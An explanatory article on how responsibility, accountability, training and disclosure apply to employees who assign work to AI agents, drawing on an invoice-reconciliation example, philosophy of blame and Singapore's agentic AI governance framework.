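# End-User Responsibility for AI Agents at Work: Accountability, Training and Disclosure

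## AI agents, their users and the meaning of accountability

End-user responsibility for AI agents is the share of responsibility for an agent's work that falls on the person who assigned the task or relies on the result. At work, that person is usually an employee, such as an analyst, a programmer or an accountant. An AI agent is software that uses a language model to plan and take actions over several steps towards a goal a person has set. Agents now do work that employees used to do themselves, but the employee's name stays on the result. Employers can respond by telling users what they answer for, training them on the agent's limits, and holding them to account for the outcome. How reasonable these measures are depends on whether the user had the knowledge, time and authority to check what the agent did.

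An ordinary case shows the difficulty. An analyst in a company's finance department has an agent reconcile supplier invoices. The agent compares each of the month's invoices with its purchase order and delivery record, corrects ledger entries that don't match, and prepares the matching invoices for payment. The analyst looks over the agent's summary and approves the results. Weeks later, an auditor finds that the company has paid one supplier twice for the same delivery. The invoice had arrived twice, with slightly different reference numbers, and the agent had treated the copies as separate invoices.

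### What an agent does that a chatbot does not

Experts do not agree on a definition of an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the features that most definitions share: some ability to plan, decide and act independently over multiple steps. A chatbot may run on the same language model as an agent, but the agent also has tools, which are connections that turn the model's output into operations in other systems, such as changing a database or making a payment.

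An AI agent's error can take effect before anyone has a chance to notice it. If a chatbot gives the analyst a wrong answer about an invoice, the ledger does not change until she types the answer in, and she may notice the mistake as she does so. An agent with write access to the ledger can make the mistake and record it in the same run. An agent with read-only access cannot, which is why IMDA treats the difference between read and write access as a basic factor in risk. An early error can also cause later ones. In IMDA's example, an agent invents a stock figure early in a supply-chain task and later orders too much or too little because of it. Similarly, a wrong invoice match would alter the supplier's balance, which the agent might then use to judge the next invoice.

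The user also hands over discretion. An instruction such as "Reconcile this month's invoices" leaves the agent to decide what counts as a match, how large a difference is tolerable and which exceptions to mention. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, studied what happens when agents make such decisions in ways users did not expect. They drew 23 categories of failure from 163,487 Reddit posts and then put scenarios to 73 experienced users. The failures these users rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. The study collected opinions about scenarios and did not test whether people caught the failures. Participants who had experienced a failure thought it easier to notice than those who only found it plausible, but that comparison is limited because people can report only the failures they noticed.

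The longer an agent runs, the more time can pass before its user reads what it has done. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, contrasted chatbots with agents that can work on a problem "for hours, days", as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight* reports. A user who comes back after several hours finds many steps already finished.

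### Who controls what

Four parties shape the result. IMDA's map of the supply chain has more because it lists tool makers and platform companies separately, but these four are enough to describe the user's position. "Provider" can cover both the model developer and the agent provider.

| Party | What it controls | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The training of the language model, and so how well it reads, plans and follows instructions | How often the model misreads a reference number |
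| Agent provider | The agent's standing instructions, tools, default checkpoints and display | Whether a duplicate check runs, and whether near-identical invoices appear on the screen |
| Employer | The choice of task, the agent's access to systems, the user's training and workload | Whether the agent may write to the ledger or release payments, and how long the analyst has for the check |
| End user | The request, any settings the employer leaves open, the check and the decision to accept | What the analyst asked for and which invoices she opened before signing |

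One organisation can fill several of these positions. A company that builds its own agent and gives it to its staff is both agent provider and employer.

The division of responsibility between employer and user also varies between workplaces. CodeBuddy, a coding agent that the Chinese technology company Tencent described to IMDA, can read files without approval but needs approval to edit them. Approval for an edit lasts for one session, while approval for an operating system command can last for the whole project. Either the organisation or the individual programmer can set a project's default permissions. A programmer who loosens them makes a decision that management would make in another workplace, and takes on part of the responsibility for it.

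PwC Singapore, which uses agents to draft sections of internal reports, leaves far less to the user. A central team chooses the model, writes the prompts, configures the tools and handles model changes. The people who use the drafts review them for accuracy and completeness and approve them, so they have control only after most of the choices that could have caused an error have been made. The invoice analyst is in much the same position.

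### Cause, duty, liability and blame

After the double payment, several people may call the analyst responsible and mean different things by it. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these meanings using a scheme adapted from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

Causal responsibility means that someone or something was a cause of what happened. They suggest a test that is easy to meet, in which a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together were sufficient for the result. The double payment required the model's misreading, a payment tool without a duplicate check, the employer's decision to connect the model to the tool, and the analyst's signature. All four meet the test, so asking who caused the payment does not single anyone out.

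Role-responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. If the analyst's job includes checking the agent's matches, she has that duty before anything goes wrong. Porter and colleagues add that such a duty should be clear, suited to its context, achievable given the person's abilities and support, and compatible with the person's other duties. They give the instant human takeover of a self-driving vehicle as an example of an unachievable duty.

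Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or to bear a penalty. Porter and colleagues treat causation as a condition of liability. However, *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on AI in safety-critical systems, allows that a party can be vicariously responsible without contributing to the harm. The familiar example is an employer who must pay for an employee's mistake. Blame is a moral judgement that someone deserves reproach. Liability and blame can fall on different parties. For example, the company may bear the whole loss from the double payment while colleagues and managers blame the analyst.

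In this scheme, an AI agent can cause an outcome and have tasks, but it cannot be liable or blameworthy. No legal system recognises an AI system as a legal person, and Porter and colleagues argue that it is not a moral agent either, because it cannot choose to act differently. Any liability or blame that a human assistant would have borne must therefore fall on one of the people or organisations around the agent, or on nobody.

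In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) takes a minority position that assigns users more responsibility. Under what he calls the Downstream Principle, whoever accepts an offer or a result is responsible for accepting it. The agent software accepts the model's recommendations, the agent's owner has the ultimate responsibility for the agent, and the end user has the final responsibility for using the whole chain. He also imagines that the law might one day treat advanced agents as it treats minors, and later as responsible individuals. The Downstream Principle depends on the recipient's freedom to refuse. An analyst whose employer has made the agent part of her job has little freedom to refuse it, so in her case Burgess's reasoning places responsibility on the employer.

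### Accountability

The central point in accountability is to whom a person is responsible, which Porter and colleagues' scheme leaves mostly implicit. The standard definition comes from public administration. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor answers. The actor is obliged to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

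Bovens wrote about European public bodies, but the forums he lists include superiors, auditors, courts and professional associations, and nearly every office worker has a superior. In the invoice case, the analyst is the actor and her finance manager is the forum. She has to explain why she signed. The manager can ask which invoices she opened and why she did not question two identical amounts to one supplier, and then decides whether her check was good enough. She may be reprimanded or lose her signing rights. The outcome may also be favourable, because Bovens writes of "consequences", where others write of "sanctions", to leave room for informal effects and rewards.

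He regards the possibility of consequences as essential, because without it the actor is only supplying information. Accountability does not require an actual penalty, but the actor must know that consequences could follow. People who expect to be questioned may adjust their conduct beforehand, and an employer who wants users to check more carefully is relying on them to do so.

The definition excludes transparency and control, which companies often offer in place of accountability. Transparency is necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because a record can be open to everyone without any particular forum examining it. Keeping a complete log of the agent's actions does not make anyone accountable until someone reads it and questions a person who must answer. Control is a wider category than accountability and includes orders, rules and incentives that steer conduct in advance. An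 approval checkpoint, where the agent must stop until a person agrees, is a form of control, and accountability begins when someone has to justify the approval.

In large organisations, so many people contribute to an outcome that an outsider can hardly tell who should answer for it. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. He says a forum can respond by holding the organisation itself to account, starting with the person at the top, picking any member to answer for all, or judging each individual by their actual contribution. He finds individual accountability the most morally defensible basis for penalties, but it is also the most laborious. For the double payment, someone would have to establish what the analyst could have seen on her screen, who gave the agent its access and who decided how much time she had, which would take much longer than treating the signature as the whole answer.

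The analyst can explain her own conduct, including what she asked for, what she checked and why she accepted the result. She cannot explain why the model treated two reference numbers as two invoices. Asking the agent may not help, since IMDA cautions that a model's displayed reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did. A fair account from her therefore covers how she delegated the task and checked the result.

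Handing a task to an AI agent gives it the authority to act but leaves people accountable. Some definitions of delegation blur this distinction. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) includes the transfer of responsibility and accountability, along with authority, in its definition of intelligent delegation. Between people that can be partly true, because a human assistant can be called before the manager and lose the job. An agent can generate an explanation, but it has nothing to lose.

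### How much the user can know

The quality of the analyst's account depends on what she could see, which other people largely decide when they place the checkpoints. Engineers have graded such arrangements for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote operation of undersea equipment. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines the levels by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. It argues that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so developers can make the same model with the same tools wait for approval at every step or run to the end alone. Singapore's framework, which cites the paper, reduces the five roles to four levels.

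At the lowest level, the agent proposes and a person approves every action. The analyst sees each match before it enters the ledger and can learn as much about it as she takes the time to read. The drawback is that this is slow. One Reddit user, as paraphrased by Mittal and colleagues, complained that babysitting the agent's actions took several times longer than doing the work alone.

When agent and user collaborate, the agent stops at significant steps, such as a database change or a payment, and the user can step in at any moment. Feng and colleagues describe a version in which the user edits the agent's plan, follows its progress in a shared document and can take over the work. The analyst would know the plan and the entries that came up for approval, but unless she went looking, she would know less about the work in between, such as which invoices the agent had accepted without raising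 a problem.

With still more autonomy, the agent does the work and needs the user's approval only for critical steps, such as a payment above a fixed amount, or when something fails. A rule, or the agent's own classification, determines what the analyst is asked to review. Feng and colleagues list as an open problem how an agent can reliably recognise consequential actions. The analyst would never be asked about a double payment below the limit, and if she received no request, she could not tell whether the invoices were in order or had merely failed to trigger the rule.

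At the highest level, the user observes while the agent finishes the task without approval, and people may audit its actions afterwards. The analyst can still discover the double payment and ask for the money back, but she cannot stop it. This may be good enough for work that is easy to undo. Dayos, an automation company whose account appears in IMDA's framework, says its agent resolves about 60% of internal IT tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer, subject to a biweekly audit of a sample. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent does not touch the remaining 10%. The company gives no error rates, so its example shows how an employer can divide work by risk, but not how well the division works. A finance department could similarly let the agent suggest matches freely but require a person to approve every payment.

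A user who is able to spot an agent's errors may still miss them because of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much. IMDA notes that this bias is strongest where the system has performed reliably in the past, which makes it hard to correct by improving the agent. After months of correct invoice matches, checking the next one carefully feels like wasted effort, and for most invoices it would be. Feng and colleagues warn that users may likewise drift into rubber-stamping when they have little to do except approve.

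An employer can look for signs that people are approving an agent's actions without checking them. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change the agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate is ambiguous, because an analyst who rejects nothing may have a good agent. Very short response times are stronger evidence. If she approved each invoice within a second or two, she can hardly have compared it with the purchase order.

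## When it is fair to hold a user responsible

Philosophers usually set two conditions for holding someone morally responsible for an action. The person must have had enough control over it and known enough about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) treats each condition as necessary and the two together as sufficient, so a person who fails either has an excuse. The analyst who approved the double payment may have failed both, and whether she did depends largely on other people's decisions.

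### Control and knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes one standard notion of control as the power to have done otherwise. The analyst had no such power over the matching, which the agent finished before she saw any of it, but she could have opened more invoices or refused to sign the approval. If the agent could have released payments without her approval, she would have had nothing to refuse. The control of someone who delegates to an agent therefore depends on whether they can still stop the result and whether their employer lets them.

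The knowledge requirement is harder to specify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who presses a wall button, thinking it is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill that a woman is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. To be blameworthy, he would have to be aware of what he was doing, its moral significance and its likely consequences. Some philosophers add that he must have believed he had an alternative. The analyst knew that she was approving payments, that overpaying a supplier harms the company and that she could hold the batch back, but she did not know that two of the invoices were the same.

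Philosophers disagree about how specific her knowledge of the consequences had to be. Some would blame her only if she believed this kind of error could occur, so an analyst who had never heard of an agent being misled by reference numbers would have an excuse. Others think it is enough that she expected some general kind of harm. The looser standard suits office work better, because people who check accounts are supposed to find errors that nobody predicted. But it is so easy to meet that anyone who has read a notice that AI makes mistakes would count as informed, even if the notice didn't tell them where to look.

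Other philosophers hold that a person can be to blame for something they did unwittingly if they should and could have known better, given the evidence, their abilities and the opportunity to think about it. Managers tend to judge employees this way. The analyst could have known about the duplicate if her screen showed two identical amounts to one supplier and she had an hour for the review, but not if it showed only a total and a green tick.

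### The responsibility gap

Excusing the user does not automatically make somebody else responsible. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody has enough control over some machines to take the blame for what they do. In the traditional arrangement he described, a manufacturer specifies in the operating manual what the machine will do. This transfers control to the operator, who can then predict the machine's behaviour. The operator is responsible for the results if the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. The manual may be unwritten, as with a candle. Someone who burns down their house with one is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

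Machines that learn while they operate do not fit this arrangement. Matthias imagined an office lift that adapts to traffic and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the lift would learn, and the operator did not tell it to wait. Society already handles accidents that are nobody's fault by sharing the cost through taxes and insurance. Matthias worried that such cases would multiply as people came to depend on learning machines, and that society would either leave them unresolved or unjustly blame people who had too little control.

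The user of an AI agent is in a similar position to the user of the machine Matthias had in mind, even if the agent's model, unlike that machine, does not learn from one request to the next. No manual lists everything the agent might do when asked to reconcile a month's invoices. As Burgess points out, the specification of such a system in effect changes with each request.

However, a user can reject what an agent has done without having predicted it. The analyst could not foresee that the agent would treat one invoice as two, but she could compare the two copies. Matthias considered relying on human checks for a system that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images. He rejected the idea because the system was meant for places without an experienced pathologist, and because nobody would need such machines if each could have a human expert to control it. His objection holds where checking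 takes as much expertise and effort as doing the work. Where checking takes much less, as it often does with invoices, a user can have real control over the result, and the responsibility gap is narrower. The gap widens again when supervision becomes impossible "for economic reasons", which Matthias lists alongside machines that are too fast or too well informed for a human to supervise.

### The moral crumple zone

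Matthias was concerned that nobody could fairly take the blame, but in practice people often blame someone anyway. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how responsibility for an automated system's failure can fall on a person who had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

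Elish's main historical case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident but had chosen not to shut down the reactor, and maintenance workers had followed instructions to test valves in a way that saved time and money. Newspapers nevertheless blamed the accident mainly on human error. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but argues that the public account left out the people who had decided what the operators could see.

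The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, followed a similar pattern. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed over control, and the plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and was beginning to replace them, but this plane still had the old ones. Elish notes that under the certification rules an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so only the pilot can be at fault when the handover fails. An approval checkpoint can have the same effect. If an agent stops and asks for approval, as its designers intended, any error appears to belong to the person who approved the action. Employees who supervise agents can therefore be held responsible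 for decisions they no longer meaningfully control.

Blame does not always go to the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the manufacturer took the blame. The technicians could notice the malfunction only when patients reported pain. The accidents also became public only after months of inquiry had traced them to the software. Elish infers that moral crumple zones are most likely to form soon after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has investigated properly. Even without publicity, a manager in a hurry may likewise skip the investigation and blame the analyst who signed the work.

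Elish studied how Americans perceived blame in a few heavily publicized accidents, not how courts assigned liability. These cases show that blame can be misplaced, but not how often. The analyst's situation also differs from those accidents because she did not have to react within minutes. If she had a whole afternoon and spent it on something else, she is not in a moral crumple zone.

### Blame for delegating in the first place

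One reply is that the analyst should not have given the agent work she could not check. Ignorance does not excuse someone who is to blame for being ignorant. Holly Smith, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, uses the term "benighting act" for an act that leaves a person unaware of the wrong they later do. The man in the treadmill case would have committed one if he had thrown away the instruction booklet unread when the fitness centre hired him. Similarly, an analyst who gives the agent a month's invoices when she has only ten minutes to review them has made herself unable to check them properly. Burgess reaches a similar conclusion from his Downstream Principle. He adds that users have usually accepted terms that make them responsible for using the tool safely, though perhaps long ago and without much thought.

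But the analyst may not have realised that delegating was wrong either. If ignorance excuses her for the approval, it should also excuse her for the decision to delegate, unless she was to blame for that ignorance too, and the same test applies to each earlier decision. Some philosophers conclude that all blame must trace back to a moment when the person knowingly did wrong. Few people knowingly do wrong when they start an agent, and most philosophers reject a standard that would excuse nearly everyone. A more moderate view requires only that the person was aware of a real risk. An analyst who knows that agents mismatch invoices and that she will have no time to check meets that standard. She is to blame for taking the risk, so a colleague who did the same thing and happened to get a batch without errors is equally to blame.

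The reply is much weaker when the employer ordered the use of the agent. Managers then chose to delegate and decided how long the review could take, so if anyone committed a benighting act (an earlier choice that leads to later ignorance), they did. The analyst may also have believed that she had no alternative. Philosophers developed these conditions for individuals rather than for employees under instruction, but the conditions seem to apply to such employees without much difficulty.

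Even under an order, the analyst can use the time she has, avoid claiming a check she did not make, and tell her manager that she cannot review the whole batch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Carolina Sartorio that people can be blameworthy even if they believed they could not have done otherwise, as long as that belief did not affect their deliberation. So an analyst who would have approved everything unread anyway cannot use the order as an excuse. But whether it is fair to expect her to speak up depends on how managers treat people who do. Elish notes that the balance of power at Three Mile Island may have kept worried operators quiet. If the analyst warns her manager and the manager tells her to carry on, the manager has taken over the risk.

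Many workplaces fall between letting employees choose whether to use an agent and ordering them to use one. An employer may make agents optional but set targets that nobody can meet without one. It would then be unfair to treat an employee's use of an agent as a free choice, since the only alternative was to miss the target.

### When checking is worth the user's time

Even a user who is able to check will weigh the effort against what she stands to lose. The model below is an illustration devised to show how that calculation works. It is not a published result, and all its figures are invented. A user gains by checking an output when

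s × p × d × L > c

- s is the share of the loss that the user bears.
- p is the chance that the output contains a serious error.
- d is the chance that checking finds the error.
- L is the size of the loss.
- c is the cost of checking.

Suppose that a serious error costs $5,000 and a check costs $30 of the analyst's time.

| Situation | s | p | d | Value of a check to the user | Does it pay at $30? |
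|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user bears the whole loss | 1 | 2% | 0.6 | $60 | Yes |
| The user bears a tenth of the loss | 0.1 | 2% | 0.6 | $6 | No |
| The agent makes a tenth as many errors | 1 | 0.2% | 0.6 | $6 | No |
| The user seldom recognises an error | 1 | 2% | 0.2 | $20 | No |

In two of these situations, a check costs $30 but is worth only $6 to the user, so the user skips it. This is a problem for the employer when the user bears only a tenth of the loss, because the check would have prevented $60 of expected loss, most of it the employer's. When the agent is more reliable, the check would prevent only $6 of expected loss in total, so skipping it is sensible for everyone. An error will still get through occasionally, but punishing the user for it would mean punishing a decision the employer would have agreed with beforehand.

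Accountability changes s, the share of the loss that the user bears. Employees seldom pay for a loss themselves, so s has to include the value they place on avoiding a reprimand or the loss of signing rights. With the other figures as in the first row, checking becomes worthwhile for the user once she bears more than half of the loss. Too large a penalty can encourage wasteful checking. If the agent errs only 0.2% of the time, a penalty worth five times the loss would make checking break even for the user, even though she would be spending $30 of working time to prevent $6 of expected loss.

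The formula assumes that the user faces the same consequences for an error she looked for and missed as for one she never looked for. Suppose instead that her manager asks how she checked and excuses her if she checked properly. Checking then protects her from the whole expected penalty, so its value to her in the first row rises from $60 to $100. This is fairer, because she is no longer blamed for errors a careful person would have missed. But the extra $40 does not come from preventing more losses, and a manager who accepts any check as proper will encourage superficial checks.

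Training works mainly by raising d. A user who recognises only one serious error in five gets $20 of value from a check that costs $30, even if she bears the whole loss. Raising the penalty might make her look at more invoices, but she would still miss most of the errors in them. Training that taught her to recognise four in five would raise the value to $80. Teaching people to write better instructions is not enough to do that. In *The Integrator Advantage*, a position paper with no field data, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) argue that staff also need to be able to verify outputs and know when to pass a problem on.

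Disclosure changes what the user believes about p and L. If the agent errs 2% of the time and she thinks the figure is 0.2%, she will think a check worth $60 is worth only $6 and skip it in good faith. Whoever withheld the error rate then bears part of the responsibility. Matthias similarly allowed that manufacturers might be responsible for selling a learning machine without properly describing its dangers in the manual. He did not think statistics could settle who was responsible for a particular failure, since a machine with an excellent average can still fail on a given occasion. An error rate can still help the user decide how much to check, but she also needs to know where errors tend to occur to decide which outputs to check.

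### More work than anyone can check

All of this assumes the user has time for every worthwhile check. Suppose the agent produces 50 outputs a day and each takes 20 minutes to check. Checking them all would take 16.7 hours, and in an eight-hour day with no other work, the analyst could check only 24. No matter how severe the penalty, she would have to sign the other 26 unchecked or spend less than ten minutes on each output. If 2% of outputs contain a serious error, she can expect about one a day.

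*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) builds a general argument on this limit, with software development as its main example. It defines a responsibility vacuum as a situation in which a decision has taken effect, but nobody had both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. Capacity means being able to work out, in the time available, what went into the decision, what the agent did with it and how it could go wrong. The paper compares the rate at which agents produce decisions, G, with the rate at which a person can properly verify them, H. While G stays at or below H, the person who approves the decisions can also understand them. When G is far above H, approval becomes a ritual based on substitutes for understanding, such as a message that the automated tests have passed. In the paper's example, G is 50 decisions a day and H is 24.

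A responsibility gap can arise even with a fairly predictable agent, because there is too much for the reviewer to read. The gap is easy to overlook because an approval after careful reading and an approval after a glance leave the same entry in the records. If the work later fails, the reviewer may point to the tests, only to find that they relied on the agent's own report that it had finished. Her signature is still on the approval, but blaming her would make her a moral crumple zone, someone held responsible for a failure she had little control over.

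All of this can happen without automation bias. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that when there is too much to verify, even attentive and well-trained reviewers cannot avoid relying on substitutes. Training can only raise the volume at which the problem begins. If the analyst learned to check an invoice in 10 minutes instead of 20, she could check 48 a day, which is almost enough. But if her employer responded by doubling the number of invoices, she could check only the same share as before.

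The argument is purely conceptual. It is limited to decisions that are irreversible or expensive to get wrong, and it includes no data on where the threshold lies. Its claim that review stops working altogether beyond that threshold, rather than getting gradually worse, does not follow from a shortage of time. A reviewer who cannot check every output can still check those most likely to contain serious errors. Suppose that ten of the 50 outputs each have an 8% chance of a serious error and the other 40 each have a 0.5% chance, which gives the same 2% average. For a user who bears the whole loss, checking one of the risky outputs is worth $240, and checking one of the others is worth $15. Checking only the ten risky outputs would take three hours and 20 minutes and cover 80% of the expected errors. But she can do this only if someone tells her which ten they are.

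Romanchuk and Bondar argue that adding more automated checks makes the problem worse, because reviewers turn to the test results and spend less time on the work itself. That may well reduce what reviewers understand, but it does not necessarily let more errors through. A simple duplicate check could have stopped the double payment even if the analyst understood nothing about it.

The paper describes three options for an employer whose agents produce more than its staff can verify. The employer can slow the agents to the rate at which people can check their work, and give up much of the speed it bought them for. It can make someone responsible for a whole batch or system instead of each decision, and that person must accept that some errors will get through. Or it can let the system act on its own authority and treat the results as the organisation's liability. In the invoice example, slowing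 the agent would mean giving the analyst at most 24 outputs a day. If she became responsible for the batch, her manager could fairly ask how she chose which invoices to check, but not why she missed one that a sensible selection left out. If the company let the agent pay invoices by itself, it should stop asking for her signature.

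## What laws, official guidance and professional rules require

Under Singapore's voluntary framework for AI agents, employers should tell staff what an agent may do, train them to recognise its usual failures, and monitor how they approve its work. Binding rules are much less specific about the people who use agents. The European Union requires employers to support their staff's understanding of AI but does not set a level that staff must reach. In the United States, a Senate bill would make some users of agents liable, but only for hacking, and it has not become law.

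### How Singapore's framework divides the duties

IMDA published the framework in January 2026. Version 1.5 followed on 20 May, after more than 60 companies had commented. The advice is for organisations that use agents, whether they build or buy them, and most of it is things they "should consider".

IMDA divides the work within an organisation among four groups. Senior managers decide what agents may be used for and which data they may reach. Product teams design and test the agents and teach people to use them responsibly. Security teams set baseline protections and look for weaknesses. Users have to use agents ethically and responsibly, attend required training, follow the organisation's policies and report problems promptly.

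The users' listed duties do not include checking the agent's work, so an analyst could attend every course, follow every policy, report every bug and still approve the double payment. Checking comes up later, as an example of something an organisation might ask of users, and in the advice on oversight. This leaves each employer free to decide how much checking a task needs, but the analyst cannot tell from the list how carefully she has to read before she signs.

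The employer's own duties begin earlier, when it chooses which tasks to give an agent. IMDA lists factors that make an agent's errors more harmful, such as access to sensitive data and actions that are hard to reverse, and factors that make errors more likely, such as a complex task or freedom to decide how to do it. Version 1.5 added the complexity of the whole system and the use of third-party products. Paying invoices is a risky task by these criteria because financial transactions leave little room for error and IMDA counts payments among the irreversible actions.

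After restricting the agent, the employer has to decide whether it can accept the risk that remains. The framework does not discuss what this means for blame, but managers who accept an occasional duplicate payment cannot fairly treat each one as proof of carelessness.

Under the framework, a user should also generally not be able to give an agent permissions that she lacks herself, and the organisation should keep a record of what she delegated. Each agent should have its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. The record should show whether the agent acted independently or on behalf of a particular user. An auditor could then distinguish the user's own actions from those the agent took on her behalf.

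Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, told IMDA in a case study that its human resources director authorises its payroll agent before each monthly run. The authorisation specifies which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total transfer. Hardware blocks any action outside those terms. The director can therefore answer for exactly what they authorised. The maximum works well against a wildly excessive payment, but a duplicate payment small enough to fit under it would still go through.

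### What users should be told

IMDA distinguishes people who interact with an agent acting for the organisation from people who integrate an agent into their own work, where it acts on their behalf. The first group includes customers who write to a service agent and employees who ask a human resources agent a question. The second includes programmers who use coding assistants and staff who automate office processes. An employee can belong to both groups, for example if she asks one agent about her holiday entitlement and has another reconcile invoices.

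People who only interact with an agent mainly need information, and IMDA suggests giving them five items of it. People who build agents into their work should receive the same information, plus training.

| Item | What the organisation explains | What the invoice analyst would learn |
|---|---|---|
| The user's responsibilities | What the user has to do, such as double-checking the agent's information | Whether she must open every invoice or only a selection |
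| The interaction | That the user is dealing with an agent | Which ledger entries come from the agent |
| Actions and decisions | What the agent has authority to do and decide | Whether it can release payments or only prepare them |
| Data | How the agent collects, stores and uses the user's data | Whether it keeps her corrections and instructions |
| Human contact | Who is responsible for the agent and takes complaints | Whom to call when the matches look wrong |

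Version 1.5 made two of these items more demanding. An organisation should now tell users about the agent in the interface, at the point of interaction, and not only in separate documentation. Where appropriate, it should also let users set their own approval thresholds on top of the organisation's limits. An analyst who distrusts the agent's handling of one supplier could then ask to approve every payment to that supplier. This would give her some control as well as information, but only if she had time for the extra approvals.

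The data item overlaps with the work of privacy regulators. France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, has published a note on agentic AI and data protection. Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* places the note in a fast-growing body of commentary that also includes commentary from Britain's ICO and Spain's AEPD.

The five items do not include error rates. Yet the framework advises organisations to test agents repeatedly, on varied data and across whole workflows, and to check whether an agent asks for human approval when it should. An employer that did this would know roughly how often its invoice agent failed and on what kind of invoice. The five items are only examples, so the employer could also give the analyst these results and still follow the framework.

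IMDA also says that users should have enough information to hold the organisation accountable. This reverses the usual relationship, because the employer has to explain itself to the user. The analyst could ask why nobody had installed a duplicate check, and a named contact would at least give her someone to ask. But she can hardly impose consequences on her managers, so she would be a weak forum in Bovens's terms.

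Workday, a US company that sells software for finance and human resources, has put much of this into practice with its own staff. Workday tells them in the interface that they are using an AI tool with a limited range of actions. Factsheets explain that its recruiting and scheduling agents can compare candidates with job requirements, summarise profiles and send reminders, but cannot decide on hiring or promotion or initiate changes to worker records. The limits may be more useful to recruiters than the list of capabilities, because they show which decisions recruiters still have to make.

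For sensitive tasks, Workday's agents also list the data used, the main factors and any noted uncertainties with each recommendation. A recruiter can use this information to see which parts of an application to reread. It is less useful as evidence that the recommendation is sound, because IMDA itself cautions that the reasoning a model displays may not be what produced the result.

### What employees should be taught

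The training that IMDA recommends for people who build agents into their work covers three subjects.

- **How agents work.** Users learn which tasks suit an agent and which do not, how to write instructions, and what the agent is able to do. An employer might, for example, forbid the use of an agent on confidential data.
- **How to oversee them.** Users learn common failures, such as invented information or an agent stuck in a loop after an error. They get refreshers on new features and frequent mistakes, and a way to report wrong actions so that someone can correct the process.
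- **What they may forget.** Users learn how reliance on agents can erode basic skills, and the employer gives them enough training and practice to keep those skills.

Only part of this list helps a user find errors. Knowing that agents invent information makes the analyst suspicious in general, but she needs training on her own agent and task to learn to compare invoices with slightly different reference numbers.

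X0PA, a company that sells recruitment software, describes training that teaches users where its agents are weak. The agents can misread unconventional careers and are less confident about candidates with little recorded history, and an interviewing agent may miss context such as a candidate's way of communicating. A recruiter with this training knows which applications to read herself. The equivalent for the analyst would be a short list of the invoice types the agent had mismatched, and the feedback loop that version 1.5 added to the training advice would help keep it up to date.

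A list like that can also go out of date when the model changes. IMDA now advises organisations to formally review changes to their agents, because a small change to one agent can affect others that depend on it. Refresher training would then have to be timed to changes in the agent, as an annual course might come too late.

Ant International, a payments company, is trying out a method in which users describe a goal in plain language and a tool turns it into a step-by-step specification that they can read and edit. The tool converts the specification into code only after the user confirms it. In the company's example, a security analyst asks about suspicious outgoing connections, and the tool proposes which file names, file paths and destinations to examine. With this method, a finance analyst could notice before the agent runs that the specification has no step for finding duplicates. Reading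 one page of rules takes much less time than reading a month of invoice matches, although correct rules do not guarantee that the agent will read each invoice correctly.

Training about agents cannot replace knowledge of the work itself. Version 1.5 says organisations should ensure that the people who oversee agents have enough expertise to evaluate what the agents do. Its example is "vibe coding", in which people produce software by describing what they want to a model. These users may lack the engineering knowledge to judge whether the code is robust. If so, their approval is a weak check, and their employer would have to find a qualified reviewer or avoid using the code for anything important.

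The advice on skill loss concerns the supply of such reviewers, because agents tend to take over the entry-level tasks that teach new staff the job. If an agent reconciles every invoice from an analyst's first day, she may never learn what a bad match looks like, and a few years later she may be the senior person who has to approve the agent's matches. Version 1.5 also treats skill loss as a risk to business continuity, because staff may no longer know how to do critical work by hand when the agent fails or becomes unavailable.

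IMDA advises employers to identify the core abilities each job requires and to give people enough training and practice to retain them. In a finance department, this could mean that an analyst reconciles some suppliers' accounts herself each month, which would take up some of the time the agent was supposed to save. Its framework does not specify how much practice is enough, and the amount presumably differs from job to job.

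### How people should approve an agent's work

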